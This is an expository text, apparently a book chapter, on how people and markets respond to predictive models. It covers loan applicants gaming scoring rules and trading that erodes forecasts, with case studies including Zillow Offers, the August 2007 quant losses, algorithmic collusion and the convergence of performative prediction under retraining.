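The method works with rules that pay people in proportion to a score. Suppose the payment is α + βx, where x is some behaviour, such as the number of calls a person makes. The person's natural level is x₀, and moving away from it costs ½c(x − x₀)². The person's best choice is x = x₀ + β/c, so people change their behaviour more when the reward rate β is higher or the cost parameter c is lower.

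If everyone has the same c, everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount, and the decision-maker can subtract the shift through α. Manipulation adds β × β/c = β²/c to a person's payment, so if c differs between people, those who are better at gaming gain more. Halving the weight β cuts this unwanted part to a quarter but the useful part, βx₀, only to half. The decision-maker should therefore put less weight on behaviours that some people can change much more easily than others.

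In one simulation, an ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining did not help, because the retrained rules alternated between putting high and low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to manipulate. A rule adjusted for manipulation had an error of 7.3 on the training data, but only 6.9 once people responded. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how bad the damage can get, so the simulation does not show how large it usually is.

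To measure the effect on real people, the researchers built a smartphone app and recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi. The app imitated those of digital lenders that set credit limits based on how customers use their phones. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants based on predictions of characteristics such as income and intelligence. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery charge.

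In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the data reflected their normal phone use. In other weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A given incentive had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours, though the estimate for texts was very imprecise. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

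In the last stage, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it "guessed" that they were, for example, high earners. Participants faced either a standard rule or the adjusted one. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw how much each behaviour was worth. The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls but subtracted only 0.11 cents per text, because texts are easy to manipulate.

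The researchers compared each payment with the payment they would have made if they had known the person's true characteristic. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) over all the characteristics they tested.

| Conditions | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment, no reason to change behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use but secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
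| Rule in use and disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 points). The disclosed adjusted rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's (standard error 4.2 points), a figure the 2020 version of the paper put at about 8%. Disclosing the adjusted rule raised its error by about 11% from its own secret level. On either comparison, the adjustment prevented roughly half or more of the increase in error from disclosure.

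This is good evidence that a designer can predict which behaviours people will manipulate and make a rule more robust by allowing for that manipulation. The evidence on lending is much weaker. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so in the flat-payment weeks the researchers would have done almost as well by paying everybody the same amount. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance. A real lender with a more predictive model could lose more accuracy, and its customers would have more than a week to learn how it makes decisions.

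### How rational are applicants?

The Kenyan results also test the assumption that people respond optimally. Björkegren and colleagues used the costs they had measured to predict each rule's error when participants saw the rule. For the adjusted rule, the predicted error was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard rule, the predicted error was $7.78 but the actual error was only $4.64, so people gamed that rule far less effectively than predicted. They may have found it harder to respond to three incentives at once than to one, or they may have thought the money wasn't worth the trouble.

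In 2021, Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues had criticised the assumption of perfect rationality on theoretical grounds, arguing that perfectly rational applicants would produce sudden jumps in the data that researchers often don't see. In the loan example, a person at 550 would spend $100 to reach the cutoff of 600, while a person at 549 would do nothing, so there should be nobody between 550 and 599 and a crowd at exactly 600. Real applicants misjudge the rule, forget to act or buy a few points too many, which would blur the pattern.

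They also showed that the theory's conclusions can fail when only some people behave strategically. Suppose that half of the bank's applicants respond as before and the other half do nothing, again with 20 people at each score. A cutoff of 600 wrongly approves 500 people, the strategic half of those between 550 and 599. A cutoff of 650 keeps them out, but it wrongly rejects the 500 qualified people between 600 and 649 who did nothing. At 625 the bank makes 250 mistakes of each kind. Every cutoff from 600 to 650 gives 500 mistakes, so raising the cutoff within that range only shifts the harm from the bank to honest applicants.

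A bank that assumed everyone was a perfect strategist would choose 650 and expect no mistakes. In a related result, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming perfect rationality leads to the rule with the highest social burden. They proposed a model in which people respond to a noisy version of the rule. Their criticism suggests that a bank should measure how many people respond before it burdens qualified applicants with proving themselves. Gaming is still a problem, since half of the applicants in the example do it.

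### Secret and published rules

Many companies deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and periodically retraining the model. Secrecy clearly made the standard rule more accurate in Kenya, where the typical error was $3.78 when participants did not know the rule and $4.64 when they did. People who could not see the rule seem to have guessed badly. Across all the offers, the estimated change in behaviour went in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time under secrecy and 75.4% under disclosure.

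But the experiment tested secrecy under favourable conditions. Once participants had seen the rule for a characteristic, they never received a secret offer for the same one, so they couldn't use what they had learned. Outside an experiment, people have time to investigate. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 press report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

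In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who know the earlier rules but not the current one, as when universities publish the previous year's cutoffs. Applicants in their model respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

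A bank learns less from its mistakes when applicants respond to an old rule instead of the current one. If the bank publishes its current rule, applicants who can't reach the cutoff have no reason to alter their features, so the bank sees the true features of those it rejects. Applicants who rely on an old rule may alter their features and still be rejected. The bank then can't tell which of several starting profiles a rejected applicant had. In some cases, this multiplies the number of mistakes by k_in, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can turn into the same final one.

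These are worst-case results for decision-makers who never randomise, and they compare only the number of mistakes. They also assume that some rule available to the bank would classify everyone correctly once people had responded to it. They therefore don't contradict the Kenyan result. A new secret rule can work well for a while, and the theory describes how secrecy can backfire once applicants have a history to learn from.

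Keeping the rule secret can still lead to more mistakes when the rule is chosen at random. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, consider a bank that draws a rule at random for each applicant. They cite an earlier result by Ahmadi and colleagues that if the bank hides the rule it has drawn, it may go on making more mistakes than the best fixed rule at a constant rate forever. If it reveals the rule before the applicant responds, the rate of extra mistakes can fall towards zero. Hutton and colleagues give a method whose extra mistakes grow only with the square root of the number of applicants, which matches the best possible rate when nobody manipulates their inputs.

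With one of their simpler algorithms, the bank sometimes announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever the application contains. The applicant then has no reason to alter anything, so the bank sees their true features and later learns whether they repaid the loan. Like approving some rejected applicants at random, this costs the bank a few bad loans but gives it information it could not get otherwise. A bank might tolerate these losses on small loans but is unlikely to on mortgages.

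Some organisations can't choose secrecy anyway. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions that affect them. Disclosure also helps rejected applicants dispute an error or find out what to improve, a benefit that none of these calculations include. The Kenyan figures suggest that a lender could disclose its rule with only a modest loss of accuracy if it first measures how easily people can change each feature.

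### Applicants who ask a language model

Applicants can now ask a chatbot for help working out a secret scoring rule. Xie and colleagues simulated people who ask a chatbot how to improve their chances. They used data on hiring, loans, law school admissions, personal income and public assistance, with 1,000 simulated people in each setting. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a description of the task and the person, but not the scoring rule. Each model generated advice on how much effort the person should put into each feature, and the simulated person followed it exactly.

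On average, the advice raised people's scores and true qualifications about as much as the theoretical model predicted for strategic applicants, and sometimes more. GPT-5's advice did better than the theoretical model in two of the five settings. This is possible because the theoretical applicants approximated the rule with a straight line, which can be inaccurate when the rule is curved. The chatbots also spread effort more evenly over the features and gave more varied advice to different people.

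Xie and colleagues conclude that the standard theory is still a reasonable guide to how a whole population would respond, though not to how individuals would. This seems fair for their simulation, but the simulation leaves out most of what makes people differ from the theory. Nobody in it ignores the advice, runs out of money or lies about their qualifications. The researchers also chose how much each unit of effort would achieve. In the income and law school settings, they treated every feature people could change as a cause of the outcome, so any effort the chatbot recommended there counted as improvement, never as gaming.

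The result matters most for decisions about keeping a rule secret. The participants in Nairobi guessed poorly when they could not see the rule, but the chatbots did well without seeing it. Part of the difference is probably due to the features the rules used. It is easy to guess that a lender favors low debts and a steady income, but few people would guess that it penalizes outgoing texts. Secrecy may therefore give little protection against an applicant with a chatbot if the rule uses obvious features. A rule that uses obscure features is harder to guess, but it is also harder to justify to the people it rejects.

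## How trading on a prediction changes prices

A trader can't profit from a forecast without revealing part of it, whereas a lender can keep its scoring rule secret, at least for a while. If a model predicts that a share will rise, the trader buys it and the purchase pushes up the price, so the remaining rise is smaller than the model predicted.

Traders who find a reliable signal keep buying or selling until most of the predictable price change is gone. The asset manager AQR contrasts this with image recognition, where cats don't turn into dogs once a program has learned to recognise them.

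### How traders use up a correct forecast

Suppose a share is worth m more than its price, and n traders know this. Trader i buys qᵢ shares, and together they buy Q. Each share bought raises the price by λ, the price impact, so the gap between value and price shrinks to m − λQ. If everyone pays the final price, trader i earns qᵢ(m − λQ).

One more share brings in the remaining gap, m − λQ. But it also raises the price of the shares the trader is already buying, which costs λqᵢ. The trader therefore stops when

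m − λQ = λqᵢ.

The left side is the same for everyone, so every trader buys the same amount q, and Q = nq. Solving for q gives m/((n + 1)λ), which leaves a gap of m/(n + 1). Each trader earns q times that gap, or m²/((n + 1)²λ). Together they earn n/(n + 1)² in units of m²/λ. The table shows the results for a mispricing of 1%, with profits in the same units.

| Traders | Gap left | Profit of each trader | Total profit |
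|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

A single trader stops buying when the price has moved halfway to the predicted value, because buying more would raise the cost of the whole order. Nine competing traders close most of the gap, and each earns a twenty-fifth of what the single trader did. All nine valued the share correctly, but the return measured from the price after their trades is 0.1%, not the 1% the model predicted. A test on old prices would have shown the full 1%, because those prices don't include the effect of the traders' own orders.

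The forecast is self-negating, like an announcement that a road is quiet, but nobody has to publish it, because trading on it is enough to move the price. The calculation assumes that traders know m exactly and trade only once. Real traders disagree about values and spread their orders over hours or days, so the gap closes gradually and less exactly.

### Why some of the signal remains

If traders completely closed the gap between the price and their prediction, they could not recover the cost of finding it. Grossman and Stiglitz used this argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) to show that prices cannot reflect all information when information is costly. They called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

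Suppose each trader in the example must pay c to discover the mispricing. Traders will enter until each one's profit, m²/((n + 1)²λ), has fallen to c, which leaves a mispricing of √(λc). If c is 0.01 in the table's units, nine traders enter and leave a mispricing of 0.1%. The amount left does not depend on the size of the original mispricing, because a larger one attracts more traders, who reduce it to the same level.

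Grossman and Stiglitz also allowed traders to learn from the price. In their model, the return on a risky asset has one part that anybody can observe by paying a cost c and another that nobody can foresee. Informed traders buy more when they see good news, which raises the price, so uninformed traders can treat a high price as a sign of good news. But the supply of the asset varies at random and the uninformed traders cannot see it, so they cannot tell how much of a high price is due to good news and how much to scarcity.

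As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and those who paid have less of an advantage. Traders stop paying when those who have paid do only as well, after the cost, as those who see only the price. Suppose returns are normally distributed, the information costs c, and all traders have the same constant aversion to risk, a. Then traders stop paying when the return's variance for someone who sees only the price is e^(2ac) times its variance for someone who has paid. If ac is 0.05, the variance is about 10.5% higher for those who see only the price.

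The amount of random supply does not affect how informative the price ends up. More randomness hides informed traders' orders better, which makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it until the price is as informative as before. Cheaper information does make prices more accurate, so better data and cheaper learning programs should shrink the remaining profits, but not eliminate them as long as the data and programs cost money.

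Without random supply, the market has no equilibrium. If traders paid for information, the price would reveal all of it, so nobody would need to pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by buying the information. The government that imposed distancing after every high forecast of infections created a similar circle.

### Returns after academic publication

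To measure how quickly real traders erode a signal's predictive power, researchers need to know when the traders learned of it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) uses the date an academic journal published the signal. McLean and Pontiff collected 97 characteristics from 80 studies, such as a share's recent return or the company's sales relative to its market value, that had predicted which shares would do better than others. For most of them, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short (bet against) the fifth with the lowest.

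The researchers compared each portfolio's returns over three periods. During the period covered by the original study, the average portfolio earned 0.582% a month. Compared with that period, returns were 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, an average of 56 months later, and 58% lower after publication.

The main rival explanation for the fall in returns is data mining. Researchers who try enough characteristics will find some that fit past returns by luck, and journals prefer to publish striking results. But a pattern found by luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, years before most traders can read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall between the end of the data and publication as the most that luck can explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had read the research. Some traders probably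 saw early drafts, in which case luck explains less than 26% and trading explains more.

Returns might also have fallen because trading became cheaper over the years. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each portfolio with the average of all portfolios in the same month, and the decline after publication was still 53%. They also found that short sellers increased their bets against shares that a published signal predicted would do poorly. After publication, returns stayed higher for signals concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Both patterns are easier to explain if traders were using the research.

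### Luck, publication and cheaper trading

The 26% figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so luck could explain from 0% to 46% of the published returns, according to Chen and Zimmermann (2022) in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*. They get a narrower range from t-statistics, which divide an average return by its standard error. A worthless signal would reach a t-statistic of 4 about once in 16,000 tries, yet 74 of the 207 published signals they replicated did so. They estimate that luck explains 10% to 15% of the published returns.

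A later comparison raises a harder problem for McLean and Pontiff. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, calculated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts. For each published signal, they picked ratios that had also predicted returns over the years the original study covered. After those years, the published signals kept 53% of their original return and the unpublished ratios kept 51%. If publication had caused the decline, the unpublished ratios should have kept more of their return than the published signals did.

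The computer's themes may not have been truly unpublished, since many resembled themes in the journals, such as heavy investment or new share issues. Traders who corrected prices using a published theme would also have reduced the returns on similar ones. But the timing suggests that better technology contributed too. The strongest themes that the computer found in data from 1963 to 1980 kept their full returns on average from 1981 to 2004, then dropped to 40% of them. By then traders had fast electronic markets and could search company accounts online, whether or not a journal had described what to look for.

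Evidence from other countries also suggests that knowing about a signal is not enough to reduce its returns. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so the difference probably lies in how easily they can trade. This difference also counts against luck as the main explanation for the decline, because lucky patterns should fade in every country.

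A decline in a signal's performance is still hard to attribute to crowding, meaning that too many traders use the same signal. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, examined 72 signals and found that the date of publication was the best predictor of decline. The loss in Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk, grew by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. That could mean traders were reacting faster, or that researchers had already published the best signals and were searching harder for what was left.

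*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) tested crowding more directly by counting how many competing strategies firms launched in the same category and year. Strategies launched alongside many competitors did not decline more on average. The largest declines followed unusually strong performance in the category, as would be expected if some of that performance was luck. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that changes in volatility or trading costs can produce the same falling returns as crowding.

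### Faster prices and smaller profits

If traders use a published signal, the price should move sooner after the news that the signal relies on. *Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026) tested this with 34 signals based on company accounts, using the exact dates when American companies released their figures. Before the signals were published, shares with good signals beat those with bad ones by 0.19 percentage points in the three days around a release, and kept pulling ahead for months. After the signals were published, the three-day difference was about 0.67 points, with little drift afterwards. Average monthly profits from the signals fell from 0.53% to 0.19%.

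The larger immediate reaction after publication is stronger evidence than a fall in profits alone, because a signal that had worked only by luck would not produce one. Signals that predicted good earnings surprises produced quick gains after publication, while those that predicted bad ones produced quick losses, even though both kinds had earned money over longer periods. However, the main regression has no separate term for markets generally becoming faster since the 1990s, so some of the effect may have happened without the papers.

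In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) asked what an investor could still earn from about 200 published signals. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). "Larger companies" are those both among the 3,000 biggest and in the top 90% of the market by value.

| Period | All companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
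| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

Most of the differences between signals in the bottom right cell could be luck. If all 200 signals were worthless, their t-statistics would still have a variance of about 1, and the actual variance was 1.09. Chen and Welch infer that only about 8% of the spread reflects real differences, which lowers the estimate of the best signal's return from 66 basis points a month to about 6. Because they compare calendar periods, their result measures how much of the signals' returns has disappeared but doesn't separate the effect of publication from that of cheaper trading.

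Tiny companies also explain some disputes over whether a signal still works. Share prices used to drift for weeks in the direction of an earnings surprise. In a 2022 study, Charles Martineau found that the drift had stopped for most shares, but two papers accepted in 2025 still found it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam traces much of the disagreement to whether researchers include the smallest companies, which make up only about 3% of the market's value. Large funds can't put much money into these companies without moving the price against themselves, so mispricing can last.

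Trading costs consume much of the remaining return. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov estimate that an investor should expect about 4 basis points a month from the average signal after 2005. That figure excludes the price impact of large orders and the fees for borrowing shares to sell short, and the fees alone average 10 to 20 basis points. Combining many signals once earned 250 to 380 basis points a month before costs, but Chen and Velikov found that these combinations earned only 0 to 20 after costs in the period after 2005.

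Investors may also not trade on a profitable signal because they don't know how much to bet on it. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, measured alpha, the return beyond what a strategy's exposure to the whole market explains. Published signals still had positive alphas when they chose the bet size with hindsight, but the average alpha was close to zero when they chose it using only data from before publication.

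### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

Trading can also make a model more accurate. The best-known case is the formula for option prices that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to some date. The formula calculates the option's value using the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility.

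For *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo interviewed people who had helped build the Chicago Board Options Exchange and traded on it. In the exchange's first years, option prices often differed substantially from those predicted by the Black-Scholes formula. Traders then began carrying sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor, some of them sold by Fischer Black himself. They sold options that were overpriced according to the sheets and bought ones that were underpriced, which pushed market prices towards the predicted ones. By the mid-1980s, the two matched very closely.

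MacKenzie and Millo conclude that the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula succeeded partly because people used it. MacKenzie classes this as the strongest effect a model can have, in which using the model makes the world more like it. But trading was also becoming cheaper, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumption that trading costs nothing. And if the formula was roughly right from the start, traders might have reached similar prices by trial and error. We can't observe the same market in the 1970s with a different formula, so the interviews show how the formula could have moved prices but not by how much.

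The Black-Scholes formula stopped fitting option prices well after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. The formula assumes that one volatility applies to every option on the same share, and a higher volatility makes an option worth more. For example, if a share costs $100 and interest is zero, a three-month option to sell it at $90 is worth about $0.71 with a volatility of 20% a year and about $2.02 with 30%. Before the crash, much the same volatility fitted options at different strike prices. Afterwards, traders charged more for options that protect against a large fall, as if volatility were higher for those options than for the rest. Index option prices have kept this pattern since.

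The same theory may have made the crash worse. Many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a program that imitated a loss-limiting option by selling more as the market fell. The calculations left out the effect of a fund's own sales on the market, which was reasonable for a small fund but wrong when so many sold together. MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes it less accurate. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused, and traders might have repriced the risk of a crash after any fall of that size.

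### Zillow's house purchases

A trader's forecast can also fail because of who agrees to trade. In November 2021 the American property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which had used a pricing model to buy houses from their owners and resell them. The company wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter alone.

Suppose a model overestimates the value of half of all houses by $20,000 and underestimates the rest by $20,000, so its estimates are right on average. A company offers each owner the estimated price. Owners know what their houses are worth, perhaps because they know about a damp cellar, and accept only offers at or above that value. Only owners of overestimated houses accept, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys.

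The model would pass a test on a random sample of past sales, because its average error there is zero. Here the owners decide which offers to accept, whereas the bank with selective labels chose its borrowers itself. Lowering every offer by $20,000 would stop the overpayment, though the company would then break even only before costs.

The company can make a profit if owners will accept less for a quick sale. If they would give up $15,000, the company could lower its offers by $35,000 and gain $15,000 on each overestimated house. If they would give up $20,000, it could leave its offers unchanged, because owners of overestimated and underestimated houses would both accept and the errors would cancel out. The damage from selection therefore depends on how large the model's errors are compared with what owners will give up for a quick sale.

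It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss was due to selection. Zillow told shareholders that it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The growth of house prices had slowed that summer, which would have hurt even a company that bought houses at random. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had also raised its offers so that it could buy more houses. A shortage of workers delayed renovations, so Zillow held houses for longer while the market cooled.

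Zillow had been buying houses since 2018, and owners had always been free to refuse its low offers and accept its high ones. That selection alone cannot easily explain why losses jumped in 2021, although it probably made Zillow's other mistakes more expensive. When a model overestimates prices across the whole market, owners accept more of the company's offers, so it buys more houses while it is overpaying for them.

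Houses whose owners refused Zillow's offers could help to separate the effect of selection from that of a general slowdown. Many of these houses later sold to other buyers, and a slowdown should reduce their prices about as much as those of the houses Zillow bought. If the houses Zillow failed to buy sold for more than its estimates and the houses it bought sold for less, the difference would measure selection.

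### Funds that hold the same shares

In the week of 6 August 2007, many funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered large losses, though the overall market moved fairly little. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, 2007) reconstructs the week by simulating a simple strategy that buys recent losers and sells recent winners. The strategy lost nearly 7% over three days and recovered most of that on the Friday. Funds that had borrowed to multiply their bets lost far more, and those that sold on the Thursday missed the recovery.

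Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their shares quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then reduced their own positions, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices because they could not see the funds' accounts. The quick rebound supports their explanation, since there would have been no reason for prices to recover within days if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

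In the example of nine traders and a 1% mispricing, the traders have together raised the price by 0.9%. If one sells, the price drops by 0.1% and the others lose a little. If all nine sell, they lose the 0.9%, and the mispricing returns to 1%. The signal then looks most attractive just after its users have lost the most money. A model trained on earlier returns would not have predicted this loss, because it depended on how many other people were using similar models.

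### Models that exploit or restrain one another

A predictable model can attract opponents as well as imitators. *Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (Svozil, 2026) describes a hypothetical adversary who can simulate a trading program and set the next price. The adversary lowers the price whenever the program is about to buy and raises it whenever the program is about to sell, so the program loses on every trade, however sophisticated it is. Real opponents cannot set prices or copy a rival's program exactly, but high-frequency traders do probe for predictable orders.

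Learning programs may also compete too little. If the nine traders in the first example acted as one, they would leave half the mispricing uncorrected and share a profit of 0.25, or about 0.028 each instead of 0.01. But a trader who traded more while the others held back could earn about 0.077, so an agreement would need some way to deter cheating.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed traders who could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. Each trader was a program that used Q-learning, meaning it kept a running estimate of how profitable each action was in each situation and increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. Because the programs learned to trade cautiously, they earned more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of their information.

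They reached this result in two ways. When random trading was low and many other investors did not react to information, the programs learned to use the price as a trigger. A price that moved too far suggested that somebody had traded too heavily, and the programs responded with a period of aggressive trading that cut everybody's profits. In other conditions, the programs did not respond this way. Instead, a program that tried a large trade and had bad luck lowered its estimate for large trades and stopped making them, so it never saw the results that would have corrected the estimate. The bank that wrongly refused self-employed applicants failed to correct its estimate for the same reason.

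Aaron Brown, in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), objects to calling this collusion when the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. His objection seems right for the second mechanism, where each program has learned too little about an action it gave up. "Collusion" fits the first mechanism better, because the threat of punishment sustains the arrangement. The difference might matter to a court, but both mechanisms make the price less accurate.

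It is unclear whether trading firms' programs behave like this. In slides discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) notes that the results describe the programs after their learning had settled down. The simulated game also repeats indefinitely under the same rules, while real markets may change before such habits form. Firms also have people who inspect the results, and a new competitor that noticed the programs' caution could profit by trading more. The simulations show that programs can fail to compete even when firms don't communicate, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

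### Language models and herding

Traders who use the same language model could make the same mistake without copying one another. Suppose each of 100 traders misjudges a share's value by about $1. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is off by about 10 cents, because most of the errors cancel. If all 100 rely on the same model and it is wrong by $1, their average estimate is also off by $1. Their trades would push the price towards the model's wrong estimate, and other traders would have to correct it.

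Herding in the strict sense means ignoring one's own information to follow others. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board tested language models for it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, using a laboratory task in which participants trade one after another, each with a private clue about an asset's value. The models relied on their own clues more than people had in earlier experiments, and so herded less. But the researchers could induce the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit in settings where following the crowd was the best choice.

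The result is a reason to worry less about imitation, but not about shared errors, because the models in the experiment received different clues. Funds that ask the same model about the same news give it nearly identical information. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another. The models consistently followed the strategies he assigned them, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. The variety of trading in such a market may therefore depend more on the instructions people write than on the model they choose.

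In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn to profit from turmoil and act to make it more likely. The committee did not report finding such behaviour in British markets.

Regulators had little data to check this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported in October 2025 that many of them were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed around AI. A useful test would have to include several firms at once. In August 2007 each fund could have tested its own model on years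 of past prices without learning that its competitors would need to sell the same shares in the same week.

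## What repeated retraining converges to

A trading firm whose signal has faded, or a bank whose applicants have worked out its rule, will usually retrain its model on newer data. But if people respond to the model, the newer data partly reflect the version in use when they were collected. The retrained model changes the data again, and the firm or bank may have to retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process ends and how good the final model is.

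### Stable and optimal models

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. One can check a model for stability by comparing it with the other models on the data it produces, but checking for optimality requires evaluating each model on the data that it would itself produce.

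The two can differ even in the earlier example with two kinds of case, x = +1 and x = −1, which Perdomo and colleagues call a biased coin. The model's score is ½ + θx, and with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 the true chance that y = 1 is ½ + 0.2x + 0.1θx. Training on data from a model with parameter θ gives a new parameter of 0.2 + 0.1θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives θ = 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222, approaching the stable value 0.2/0.9, or about 0.2222.

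The performative risk, measured by squared error, works out at 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.8θ². It is lowest at θ = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Score for x = +1 | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model exaggerates, for the same reason that a forecast of 0 scored best for the petrol stations. It is not stable, because retraining on the data it produces would give θ = 0.225. The differences are tiny here, but they grow as people respond more strongly to the prediction. With ε = 0.25, the stable model has θ = 0.267 and a risk of 0.179, while the optimal model has θ = 0.4 and a risk of 0.170. The optimal model then predicts 90% for cases in which the event happens 80% of the time.

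The stable model can also be optimal. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a service that forecasts the length of a car journey. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 11, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by a tenth of a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes on rainy days is then exactly right. No other forecast does better, because the forecast changes the journey time without making it more or less predictable.

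### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough. Their theorem uses three numbers. The first, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from the best values (a loss with γ above zero is "strongly convex"). The second, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The third, the sensitivity ε, limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change. If the parameters change by a distance r, moving the data points an average of at most εr is enough to turn the old distribution into the new one.

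If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Write G(θ) for the model that training picks on the data from D(θ), and take any two models θ and φ. On the data from D(φ), the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum. On the data from D(θ), the slope at the same point may not be zero, but it is at most β times the distance between the two distributions, which is at most βε|θ − φ|. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a point with such a small slope must be close to the minimum on those data, G(θ). Hence

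|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ) |θ − φ|.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining from any two models produces two models that are closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same model wherever it starts. For someone who forecasts one number and minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the theorem's convergence rate cannot be improved without further assumptions, because on some problems retraining converges no faster.

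### Retraining that never settles

Suppose a navigation service forecasts the delay on a bypass. If it announces θ minutes, some drivers avoid the road, and the average delay becomes 10 − 1.2θ minutes. Each time, the service announces the average delay it last observed. If it starts at 5 minutes, it will next announce 4, then 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49. A forecast of about 4.55 minutes would be correct, but each forecast is 20% further from that value than the one before.

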